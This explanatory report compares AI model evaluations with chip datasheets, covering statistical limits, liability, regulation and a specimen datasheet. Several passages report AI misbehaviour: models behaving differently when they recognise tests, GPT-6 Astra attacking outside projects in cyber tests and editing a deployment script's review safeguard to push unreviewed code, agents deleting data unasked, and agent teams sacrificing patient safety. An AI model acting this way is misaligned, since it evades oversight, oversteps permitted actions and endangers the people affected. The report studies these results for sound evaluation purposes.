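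If a model can tell when it is being tested, a statistical limit on its misbehavior could be far too low. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving, which would normally support an upper limit of 0.1%. If it recognizes 41% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 1,770 tests provide information about real use, and the limit rises to 0.17%. If it recognizes 99%, only 30 informative tests remain and the limit is about 10%. The developer can't tell from the model's written reasoning which limit is right, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

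The few experiments that estimate the effect on behaviour have mixed results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra could have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced this suspicion, the drop was 57%. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, although unvoiced suspicion still could.

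Tests can also overstate a model's danger, as UK AISI's tests of Astra may have done. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by trying to slip malicious code into them. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't determine how much this influenced it. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly took to be fake, the results would be too high. A result that could be too high or too low by an unknown amount can't serve as a maximum or a minimum.

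### Teams of agents

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but customers increasingly run several together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs, with every agent running on the same Claude model. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else already costs an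 average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents, by amounts that depended on the model and the job. The second job was to recommend news articles, with a trade-off between page views and misinformation:

| Model | Fall in safety score, sepsis (points) | Fall in safety score, news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
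| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

A fall of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did. No guard band could sensibly cover this, because a band of 59 points would make most safety scores useless, and one based on Mythos Preview's result for news would be far too small for sepsis.

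Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program, so in many cases none of them ran the whole program on real data, and those that noticed a problem were less likely to fix it. On the sepsis job, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap less well on the news job.

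Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought most teams close to the single agent's score. Group chats and mutual review did not do so reliably. These experiments cover only Claude models and jobs with a built-in conflict, so the gap between teams and single agents may be smaller in ordinary work. But a developer can't derive a team's figure from a single agent's, so it has to test the team as a separate product, with its particular roles and instructions.

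### Changes after release

An AI service can change overnight while keeping its name, whereas a chip changes only by slow drift after it leaves the factory. OpenAI published safety information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and 15 days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of both. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch. A customer who compares two cards may therefore find different values for what seems to be the same model.

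Safeguards can change even when the weights don't. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes asking several variants with the same weights for help evading biosecurity screening. An early variant without the separate programs that filter biological content rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full safeguards had always refused. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been near zero or 100%, depending on which variant was tested and when.

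Customers also change the agents they deploy. Over four versions of its card-delivery agent, Nubank moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, rewrote the agent's instructions and added tools for changing a delivery address. It developed ten versions in 212 days, and then five versions of a successor in 22 days. By the time a month-long test produced a precise figure, the bank would already have revised the agent.

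Rates of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. This may be partly because the service's standing instructions changed and partly because users asked for different things. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations.

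### Driverless cars

A driverless car's operating range is much more like an amplifier's. Its maker can list the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself, and the car can check most of these with a map and its sensors. If it starts to snow, the car can stop taking passengers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also has far more evidence from real use than most AI developers publish. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This measured rate is an average over the roads that Waymo chose to serve, and it doesn't guarantee a maximum number of crashes on any of them.

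On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

California could exclude freeways from the cars' operating range because a car can distinguish a freeway from a street. Nobody could give a coding agent an equally clear instruction to avoid tasks that don't resemble its benchmark. But the list of conditions for the cars was evidently too coarse. Conditions on a freeway with a construction closure differ from those on an open one, and a map that shows only the road type doesn't distinguish them.

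### A rule for quoting figures

The evidence supports a rule with three grades:

| What the developer can show | What it can publish |
|---|---|
| Software checks every case against a listed operating range and turns away the rest, and either the tests sample that range or a program enforces the limit | A limit |
| The tests use recent cases from real use of the same configuration, but nothing can check whether a new case resembles them | A typical value, with its conditions and date |
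| The tests differ from real use in a way that changes the result by an unknown amount | No figure for deployment, only comparisons between versions tested in the same way |

Extracting fields from documents can reach the top grade. Suppose a company receives invoices from 40 suppliers, each with a fixed layout. Its software identifies the layout and sends invoices with unfamiliar layouts to a person. If the model reads the total correctly on all of 3,000 randomly chosen recent invoices, the company can be 95% confident that it misreads at most 0.1% of totals, as long as the mix of suppliers stays the same. To allow for a changing mix, the company would need to test 3,000 invoices from each supplier, or 120,000 in all. The software can guarantee only simpler properties for every invoice, such as that the extracted items add up to the extracted total.

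Developers of customer-service agents can usually support only a typical value, not a guaranteed one. When Nubank replaced the model behind its card agent with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points (95% interval 7.95 to 9.69). This result came from a live trial, so it is a good typical value for Nubank's card customers in Brazil with that version of the agent. Another bank shouldn't expect the same gain. The simulated figures belong in the bottom grade. In simulation, the new model failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the old one. The bank used that result to improve the agent's instructions before the trial, which is a better use than reporting it on a datasheet.

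Reports on autonomous coding agents need all three grades. A SWE-bench Verified score doesn't measure the share of a customer's own bugs that an agent will fix. The share of the agent's changes that the customer's own maintainers accept is a reasonable typical value, if the customer records the model, the harness and whether the agent worked alone. The 0.063% rate of serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's replays is also a reasonable typical value, but only for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI describes those results as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety outside the company.

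Like a cap on refunds, a limit on a coding agent's actions has to be enforced by a program that the agent can't alter. In one of the replays, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard in the deployment script allowed only reviewed code, so Astra edited the script to make an exception and tried to deploy the changes. If the rule had been enforced on a server the agent couldn't access, the company could have guaranteed it.

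Misuse resistance belongs in the bottom grade, because attackers choose their requests to fall outside whatever the developer tested. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average use, and its jailbreak tests leave out the safeguards that protect the public service. For persistent attackers, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all of a given number of attempts. A curve of those rates can help a customer choose between two models if it is published with the attacker, the safeguards and the date, but it can't predict how many attacks will succeed next month.

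## Who would answer for a guaranteed figure?

A developer with enough evidence to publish a guaranteed limit might still not want to, because customers would expect a repair, a refund or damages if the product failed to meet it. Chip makers accept a small part of that liability in their terms of sale. The large AI developers refuse liability for inaccurate output, although some sellers of specialized AI products have accepted some.

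### What a chip maker owes

Texas Instruments promises in its *Terms of Sale* for Europe, the Middle East and Africa that each chip will match its published specifications on delivery. A buyer has 12 months to claim and must report a hidden defect within ten business days of finding it. The promise covers every specification, though the buyer accepts that the company may not test all of them.

The terms define a specification as a measurable characteristic listed in the current datasheet, without separating typical values from limits. A claim over a typical value therefore depends on what "typical" means. An OPAx990 amplifier with an offset of 1.2 mV has four times the typical offset but still conforms, because the datasheet explains that nearly a third of units will be worse than typical. onsemi is more explicit, warning that typical parameters "can and do vary in different applications"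 and that buyers' own technical experts must validate all operating parameters, including the typical ones.

The remedy for a bad chip is small. Under Texas Instruments' *Terms of Sale For Semiconductor Products*, which apply in mainland China, the company will repair the chip, replace it or credit the buyer's account. It won't pay for removing the chip from a finished product, for rework or for lost profits. Suppose a buyer builds $1 amplifiers into instruments and then finds that 50 of them exceed the offset limit. If rework costs $100 per faulty amplifier, the buyer loses $5,000, and Texas Instruments owes it 50 amplifiers or $50.

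A designer who relies on the 1.5 mV limit is therefore relying mostly on the factory's tests and the maker's reputation. But the guarantee does establish who is at fault. The chip maker has to correct the problem if the amplifier's offset is 2 mV under the stated conditions, but if the offset is 1.4 mV and the instrument still fails, the designer allowed too little margin.

### What AI developers owe

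Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no equivalent promise. Anthropic provides its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They must also tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them.

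A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs and does not guarantee that they will be accurate. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, shows the same disclaimer in OpenAI's business terms in July 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI limit damages much as Texas Instruments does. Both AI developers cap most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Texas Instruments' Chinese terms cap it at what the buyer paid for the products at issue over the same period. So a developer could guarantee an accuracy figure without exposing itself to unlimited claims, but there is no specification that the product has to meet.

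In its agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation, so a guaranteed figure could go in that documentation. If OpenAI put a minimum accuracy there, a customer could argue that the warranty covered it, but OpenAI would point to the clause a few lines later where it disclaims any warranty that outputs will be accurate. A developer that meant to give such a guarantee would have to rewrite that disclaimer.

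The specification would also need to stay fixed. Texas Instruments' *Important Notice* ties the company's warranty to the specifications that apply at the time of sale. OpenAI, by contrast, may update its services during the contract. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI notifies the customer, whose remedy is to end the agreement.

Both AI developers accept one large risk. They defend customers against certain claims that the developers' services infringe someone else's intellectual property, and the usual cap doesn't apply. Anthropic's promise covers its training data and the outputs of authorized, paid use. It excludes claims caused by the customer's inputs, the customer's changes, or combining the service with other technology. This division is sensible because Anthropic chose the training data and customers can't inspect it. Texas Instruments similarly refuses to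 answer for faults caused by the buyer's design or the buyer's mistreatment of the chip.

### When a published figure becomes a promise

A seller can make a binding promise without using the word "guarantee" or intending to create a warranty. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". A statement such as "offset no more than 1.5 mV" can therefore create a warranty, but opinion and praise, such as "outstanding precision", don't count.

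This rule applies to goods, so it is less clear whether it covers an AI model. US courts have often treated software sold as a product as goods. They have less reason to do so when the customer never receives a copy and only sends requests to the developer's servers. Courts can still enforce a specific promise about a service under ordinary contract law.

The wording of the figure also matters. Digital Applied's summary gives Claude Fable 5's score on the coding test FrontierCode Diamond as 29.3%. That describes a past test, and it remains true even if a customer's own success rate is 10%. "Fable 5 will complete at least 25% of your coding tasks" would be a promise about the customer's results. Most figures in system cards report past results, so a customer would struggle to base a warranty claim on them even without the disclaimers.

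Under the Code, a general disclaimer usually can't cancel an express warranty that contradicts it. However, sellers often add a clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement, which can exclude promises made in advertisements or on web pages. Texas Instruments has such a clause and also states that its terms prevail over anything in a datasheet that conflicts with them.

A company can still face legal action over a figure that its contract doesn't guarantee, because US states prohibit deceptive advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination here is a statement the model made up.

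In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, maintained that it had reported its rate correctly, and complained that the press release misrepresented its settlement with the state.

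The settlement imposed no financial penalty. Pieces agreed to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers and users how to use the products and what harm the products could cause. The state didn't publish a corrected rate in its announcement, so the case doesn't show how often the software hallucinated.

Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 summaries without a single one, by the zero-failure bound. At two minutes each, a clinician would need 10,000 hours to check them. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material. But in normal use, hospitals would report only the errors they noticed, so a low number of complaints would not establish a low error rate.

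A "less than" sign also makes a figure look like a maximum. A hospital could reasonably read "<1 per 100,000" as a limit and reduce its own checks. If doctors had checked 20,000 summaries and found no severe hallucinations, reporting that result would have been less impressive, but it would have shown the hospital how much the company knew.

### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a datasheet. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. NIST and others only recommend this kind of reporting.

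Article 13 covers the test conditions. In the instructions, the provider must state the level of accuracy that it has tested and that "can be expected", along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe performance for particular groups of people.

An expected level is closer to a typical value than to a guaranteed limit because it describes usual performance. Neither article requires a minimum, a level of confidence or a share of cases that must reach the figure. Suppose a provider declares that its software ranks applicants correctly 92% of the time. An employer who measures 88% over a month has grounds to ask why, but the Act doesn't specify whether a four-point shortfall is a breach. The provider could declare a lower figure to be safe, or label 92% as an average and add a minimum. Either option seems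 to fit the Act's wording.

Still, the declaration has more force than a figure in a system card. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A provider that declared a level it had never tested would be taking a serious risk.

The Act also requires a company that uses a high-risk system to follow the instructions and, where it controls the input data, to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the company substantially modifies the system, it can become the provider and take over the provider's duties. An employer that rewrote the ranking software's scoring rules could no longer hold the original maker to the declared 92%.

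Under the original text, these duties applied to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the harmonized standards were late. A provider that follows these technical standards is presumed compliant. Without them, two providers could calculate "accuracy" in different ways. The proposal set final start dates of December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as recruitment software, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

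### A medical AI tested against a minimum

Medical regulators have had stricter requirements for years. The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the main analysis covered 819 of them. The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. They set a minimum and a target for each in advance, with input from the FDA. The target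 was the value they hoped to find, and the trial would succeed only if the data ruled out a true value below the minimum.

| | Minimum | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the program exceeded the 85% target for sensitivity. The estimate was 87.2%, but the interval reaches down to 81.8%, so the true value could be a few points below the target. The trial gives strong evidence that sensitivity is at least 75% but weaker evidence that it is at least 85%, so 87.2% would go in the typical column of a datasheet.

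For 40 participants, the researchers had no expert grading to compare with the program's output. When they assumed that the program was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval was still above the 75% minimum.

The trial was credible partly because IDx, which paid for it, couldn't adjust the program during the study. An outside company locked the software before the study began, kept the results and did all the maintenance. The trial also ran under narrow conditions. Every site used the same model of camera, and the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. The program checked each image and prompted for another if the quality was too low. It gave a result for 96.1% of the participants who had an expert grading and no result for the rest, so the software enforced part of the operating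 range.

An almost identical program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, about ten points more than in the clinic trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less selective recruitment, less experienced photographers and a stricter comparison, in which experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program did. A hospital that planned around the laboratory figure would have expected to miss 3 in 100 patients with the disease instead of 13.

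Like a bound on a benchmark score, the 75% minimum applies to an average. The program missed 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease and still met it. The average also depends on how severe the patients' disease is. The program caught 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight (97%), but 136 of the other 160 (85%).

The choice of metric affects how much a maker has to answer for differences between customers. In the trial, about 73% of the patients the program flagged had the disease. At a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, that share would be about 48% even with the same sensitivity and specificity, because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake. A maker that guaranteed "73% of our warnings are right" would therefore be answering for how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. Sensitivity and specificity depend much less on the patients, so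 they are better figures to guarantee.

The FDA now has a category for this kind of product, "retinal diagnostic software device", with its own requirements. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* calls for a description of the patients and the clinical environment in the performance tests. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, so a maker can update its software within agreed limits without applying again. Makers still run trials in the same style. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival program, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

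A change of equipment can require new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a successor to IDx-DR that works with a cheaper, handheld camera. Sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%, both lower than with the original camera, which photographs more of the retina. The lower bounds, 76.9% and 78.4%, would have narrowly exceeded the minimums from 2018.

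The same trial shows that a guaranteed accuracy means little unless the maker specifies what counts as the right answer. The program's sensitivity, measured eye by eye, was 97.3% when its answers were compared with those of experts who saw only the handheld camera's images. The same answers had a sensitivity of 79.6% when compared with those of experts who had wider, better images and a scan of the retina.

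IDx-DR's maker went further than the regulator required. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use the program, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The maker is well placed to do this because it chose the camera, wrote the instructions, tested the program on the intended patients and built in a check that rejects poor images.

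### Insurance for missed figures

A company that can't afford to back its own figure can pay an insurer to do it. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for companies that face legal claims because an AI tool underperforms. The launch publicity gave the example of a chatbot whose rate of correct answers falls from 95% when the policy begins to 85%. A single wrong answer wouldn't be enough for a payout, so the policy insures an average, measured against a baseline that the insurer has assessed.

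Other insurers have become less willing to cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. A business's ordinary insurance may therefore not cover a chatbot's mistakes.

Insurance suits the risk that a product misses its guarantee by chance. For example, a seller of invoice software might guarantee that it will read at least 99% of totals correctly each month for customers who each have 10,000 invoices a month. If the true accuracy is 99.3%, a customer should expect about 70 errors a month, and the chance of more than 100 is well under one in 1,000. An insurer with many such customers could cover those rare bad months cheaply.

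Now suppose the developer of the underlying model releases an update that lowers the accuracy to 98.8%. The expected number of errors rises to 120, and almost every customer's guarantee fails in the same month. With 200 customers insured for $50,000 each, the insurer could owe close to $10 million. Unlike a faulty amplifier, which usually affects one buyer, a faulty update affects everyone who uses the model. An insurer would probably insist that the model version stay the same, or exclude losses that follow an update it hadn't assessed.

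### Dividing the responsibility

These cases suggest a division like the tube makers' design-maximum system, in which each company answered for the variation it knew best:

| Source of variation | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|
| Model version, serving software and default settings | The model's developer, if it hosts the model |
| Prompt, harness, tools and equipment | Whoever chooses them |
| Skill of the people operating the product | The seller, if it trains them; otherwise the customer |
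| Mix of tasks or patients | The customer, unless software turns unfamiliar cases away |
| Unlucky months within a known error rate | An insurer, or a seller with many customers |

The seller of a finished application is usually better placed to guarantee an accuracy figure than the developer of a general-purpose model. Anthropic can't know whether a customer will use Claude to read invoices or to summarize medical records, so it has no single population to test. The seller of invoice software knows the task, writes the prompt and can collect recent invoices to test. Similarly, Texas Instruments answers for the amplifier's offset, while the company that builds the amplifier into a medical monitor answers for the monitor's readings.

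The monitor's designer can start from guaranteed limits on the parts, but the application's seller has to promise 99% accuracy using a model whose developer guarantees no level of accuracy and may change the service during the contract. The developer could provide much of the missing assurance without guaranteeing a benchmark score, by promising to keep a named version available until a stated date, keep its weights and default settings unchanged, and give notice before replacing it. The developer controls all of these things, and the seller could check several of them by rerunning its own tests.

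## What would a datasheet for a model contain, and what are the objections to it?

A developer that keeps a named version of a model unchanged could in principle publish a datasheet for it. Three published designs come close to such a datasheet. Each would have developers report test conditions in more detail than most model cards do, but none separates typical values from guaranteed limits for the AI's own performance.

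### Existing designs

An ML sensor is a small device that runs a model on data from its own camera or microphone and sends out only the result, such as whether a person is present. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) sketched a datasheet for such devices, and *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a full template. The template adds sections on privacy, training data, the model, environmental impact and the performance of the whole device to an ordinary hardware datasheet.

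The research team filled in one sheet for its own person detector and another for a commercial sensor from Useful Sensors, where two of the team worked. Both sheets give a range for the supply voltage and the temperature. The commercial sheet gives a "typical" operating current of 40 mA with no maximum, and its hardware table repeats the figure without the word "typical". The sheets give the models' accuracy as single measurements. The team's own model, for example, classified 75.5% of test images correctly after it was compressed to fit the chip.

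The team also tested both sensors on volunteers at several light levels and three distances. Their own detector did much worse beyond about 3 metres. With enough volunteers, a finding like this could support a limit such as "detects at least 90% of people within 3 metres", but the datasheet only describes the drop in performance.

The published test conditions contradict each other. The paper puts the volunteers at 1, 3 and 5 metres, whereas both sheets put them at 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 metres. The number of volunteers is given in different places as 38, 39 and 40. The percentages for gender and skin tone fit only 38, so the sheet's warning that the detector is about 20% less confident with darker skin is based on about five people. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet depends on the maker's accuracy and honesty, and that no organization yet certifies ML sensors.

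*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a card for models that interpret streams of readings from industrial equipment. The card defines an operating range more clearly than the other two designs do. The maker sets an acceptable range for each sensor, or uses the limits of the training data, and can then detect when live readings leave that range. The maker also simulates faults of increasing severity and plots how quickly performance falls.

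Windmann and colleagues say the maker should ideally set acceptance thresholds before testing. These are pass marks for the maker's own tests, and the card doesn't turn them into promises to a buyer. The researchers prefer realistic stress tests to formal guarantees, which they say often don't show what real disturbances a model can tolerate. Their example is a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank.

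*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) documents the test instead of the model. Its 27 questions cover who made a benchmark, what it measures, where its data came from, how it grades answers and how reliable it is. According to the factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the format of the prompt can change performance by 10%. A factsheet has a field for baseline models, whose results help readers interpret other scores, but it doesn't separate typical results from guaranteed ones. Many datasheets could cite the same factsheet in their conditions columns.

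All the filled-in examples in these three papers come from their own authors and partners. This is common. Reuel and colleagues, who audited published AI results, write that most reporting formats remain proposals and that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand.

### A specimen sheet

The sheet below illustrates the format by combining several models, so it doesn't describe a real product. The first three rows are invented examples. The coding score is Anthropic's own, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. METR measured the repeated runs, OpenAI measured the misbehaviour, and Gray Swan measured the resistance to attack.

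| Property | Test conditions | Typical value and spread | Limit and its basis | Operating range | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | Constrained decoding on; answer complete | 100% | Every complete answer is "approve" or "deny" with an amount up to $500 (by design) | Any request | Version of the decoding program |
| Formal proofs | Software delivers only proofs that a proof checker accepts | | Every delivered proof is valid (by screening) | Theorems written in the checker's language | Version of the checker |
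| Invoice totals | 3,000 randomly chosen recent invoices | No errors | At most 0.1% wrong on average, with 95% confidence (statistical) | 40 known layouts in the usual mix; others go to a person | Model, prompt and month |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | Tasks from public GitHub projects, no human help | 80.3% | | | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Repeated-run success | Tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, six runs each | About a third of tasks solved in every run, another third in some runs | | | GPT-5, 2025 |
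| Serious misbehaviour | 54,218 replayed coding tasks, checked by a monitor | 0.063% (95% interval 0.043% to 0.088%) | | OpenAI's own staff | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
| Resistance to misuse attacks | Chance of a break per attempt, which may span several messages | 1.4% chemical, 2.9% biological | | | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 |
| Usable context length | | | | | |

Anthropic could easily calculate a statistical lower bound for the coding score, say 78%, but a customer would learn very little from it about how many of its own bugs the model can fix. The bound would apply only to the score on SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least 10 of Fable 5's 80.3 points came from broken tasks.

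The interval for misbehaviour is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the 54,218 tasks are independent, and one employee's tasks tend to resemble each other. The limit is blank because no software can check whether another company's tasks are like those of OpenAI's staff.

The context-length row needs a definition before a figure. Developers advertise a context window, the most text a model accepts at once. This limit is like an absolute maximum rating, and a model may overlook facts in a long document that is well within it. A useful entry might be the length at which accuracy falls to 90% of its value on short texts. The developer would also have to choose a test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists its general long-context test as a "legacy" evaluation, though a medical long-context test is still current.

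### What a blank means

A blank limit on a model's datasheet would mean that the developer has no basis for a guarantee, so customers would have to add their own margin or run their own checks.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Because the datasheet gives a limit for output format, the shop's software never has to deal with a complete answer in the wrong form. But the limit for misbehaviour is blank, so the shop still needs a separate program to cap refunds and someone to review the agent's actions. It can spend its money on these safeguards instead of on fixing badly formatted answers.

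Readers can interpret a blank this way only if developers never leave one by accident. In the HumanEval factsheet by Bordes and colleagues, the field for size is empty, although the number of problems appears under "known limitations". A datasheet would need separate marks for "no basis for a limit", "not tested" and "does not apply". Developers would also need an agreed list of rows. Otherwise, a developer with an embarrassing blank for attack resistance could delete the row, and most readers wouldn't notice.

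### Loose limits and tuned figures

Developers might set limits so loose that nobody learns anything from them. Chip makers sometimes do this, as with the amplifier whose tested offset limit is ten standard deviations from the average.

A loose limit can still be useful. If a coding agent typically fixes 80% of a customer's bugs and its developer guarantees an average of at least 50%, a customer with 1,000 bugs should plan for about 500 to remain unfixed instead of 200. If the developer guarantees only 5%, the customer can ignore the guarantee and be no worse off than without one.

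Competition can tighten limits once several developers publish them for the same specification, because a limit that understates a product's performance helps its rivals. A regulator can also influence the limit, as the FDA did with the 75% minimum sensitivity for the eye-disease program IDx-DR.

Developers might also tune their models to the figures on the datasheet, and sellers of AI chips have many ways to do something similar. Semiconductor Engineering's *Does Your NPU Vendor Cheat On Benchmarks?* looks at neural processing units (NPUs), the parts of a chip that run neural networks. A buyer might ask how many images per second an NPU can process with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015. But thousands of versions of ResNet-50 exist. The seller can choose a convenient one, remove parts of it, or set some of its weights to zero so that the NPU can skip those calculations.

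The seller can also leave out the power used for work that the NPU can't do. Many NPUs pass some layers of a network to the chip's main processor. If the seller measures only the NPU's power, passing on more work improves the figure, even though the whole chip uses far more power.

The article promotes a rival NPU from the company Quadric and doesn't measure how often sellers do these things, but its advice is sensible and amounts to a better conditions column. Buyers should specify the exact source code, require the seller to run the whole network and ask for a list of anything left out. The article says sellers have little room to distort narrower figures, such as the number of clock cycles a particular calculation takes.

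The industry also has shared tests. MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* lists separate MLPerf benchmarks for data centres, phones, cars and very small devices, so a buyer doesn't have to judge a phone chip by a data-centre result.

A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark even when the datasheet states the test conditions precisely. Whether this is harmful depends on what the figure measures. A chip factory that adjusts its process to reduce offset makes better amplifiers, because customers want less offset. A developer that trains for SWE-Bench Pro may raise the score without making the model any better at fixing customers' bugs. Tuning is much less of a problem for rows that measure what the customer wants, such as the share of correct invoice totals, but benchmark rows need questions that the developer has never seen.

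### Cost and speed of change

A chip maker pays to screen every unit, while an AI developer pays to test each version and configuration. At ten cents a trial, the 3,000 trials needed to support a 0.1% limit cost $300, and covering 45 combinations of harness, inference engine and effort level would cost $13,500. Agent tasks cost more. At an assumed $5 a trial, one combination would cost $15,000 and all 45 would cost $675,000, which a small developer could hardly afford for every release.

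But a developer doesn't have to test every combination, because a datasheet can leave some limits blank. The developer could test the two or three configurations that most customers use and print limits only for those.

Much of the work of making a datasheet is preparation that later versions can reuse. Windmann and colleagues spent most of their effort organizing the data and the stress tests for their card. Software could then generate the card, including its metrics and graphs, fairly easily.

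A more difficult problem is that both models and benchmarks change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was on version 5.2 by November 9. Artificial Analysis has nine tests in its current index and 14 on its legacy list, including FrontierCode 1.1, which version 2.0 has replaced. A customer comparing a June datasheet with a November one might find few rows in common.

Even the version name may not identify the model that answers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a lesser model under the same name. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have measured the fallback model. A datasheet for the service should therefore give the share of requests that go to another model.

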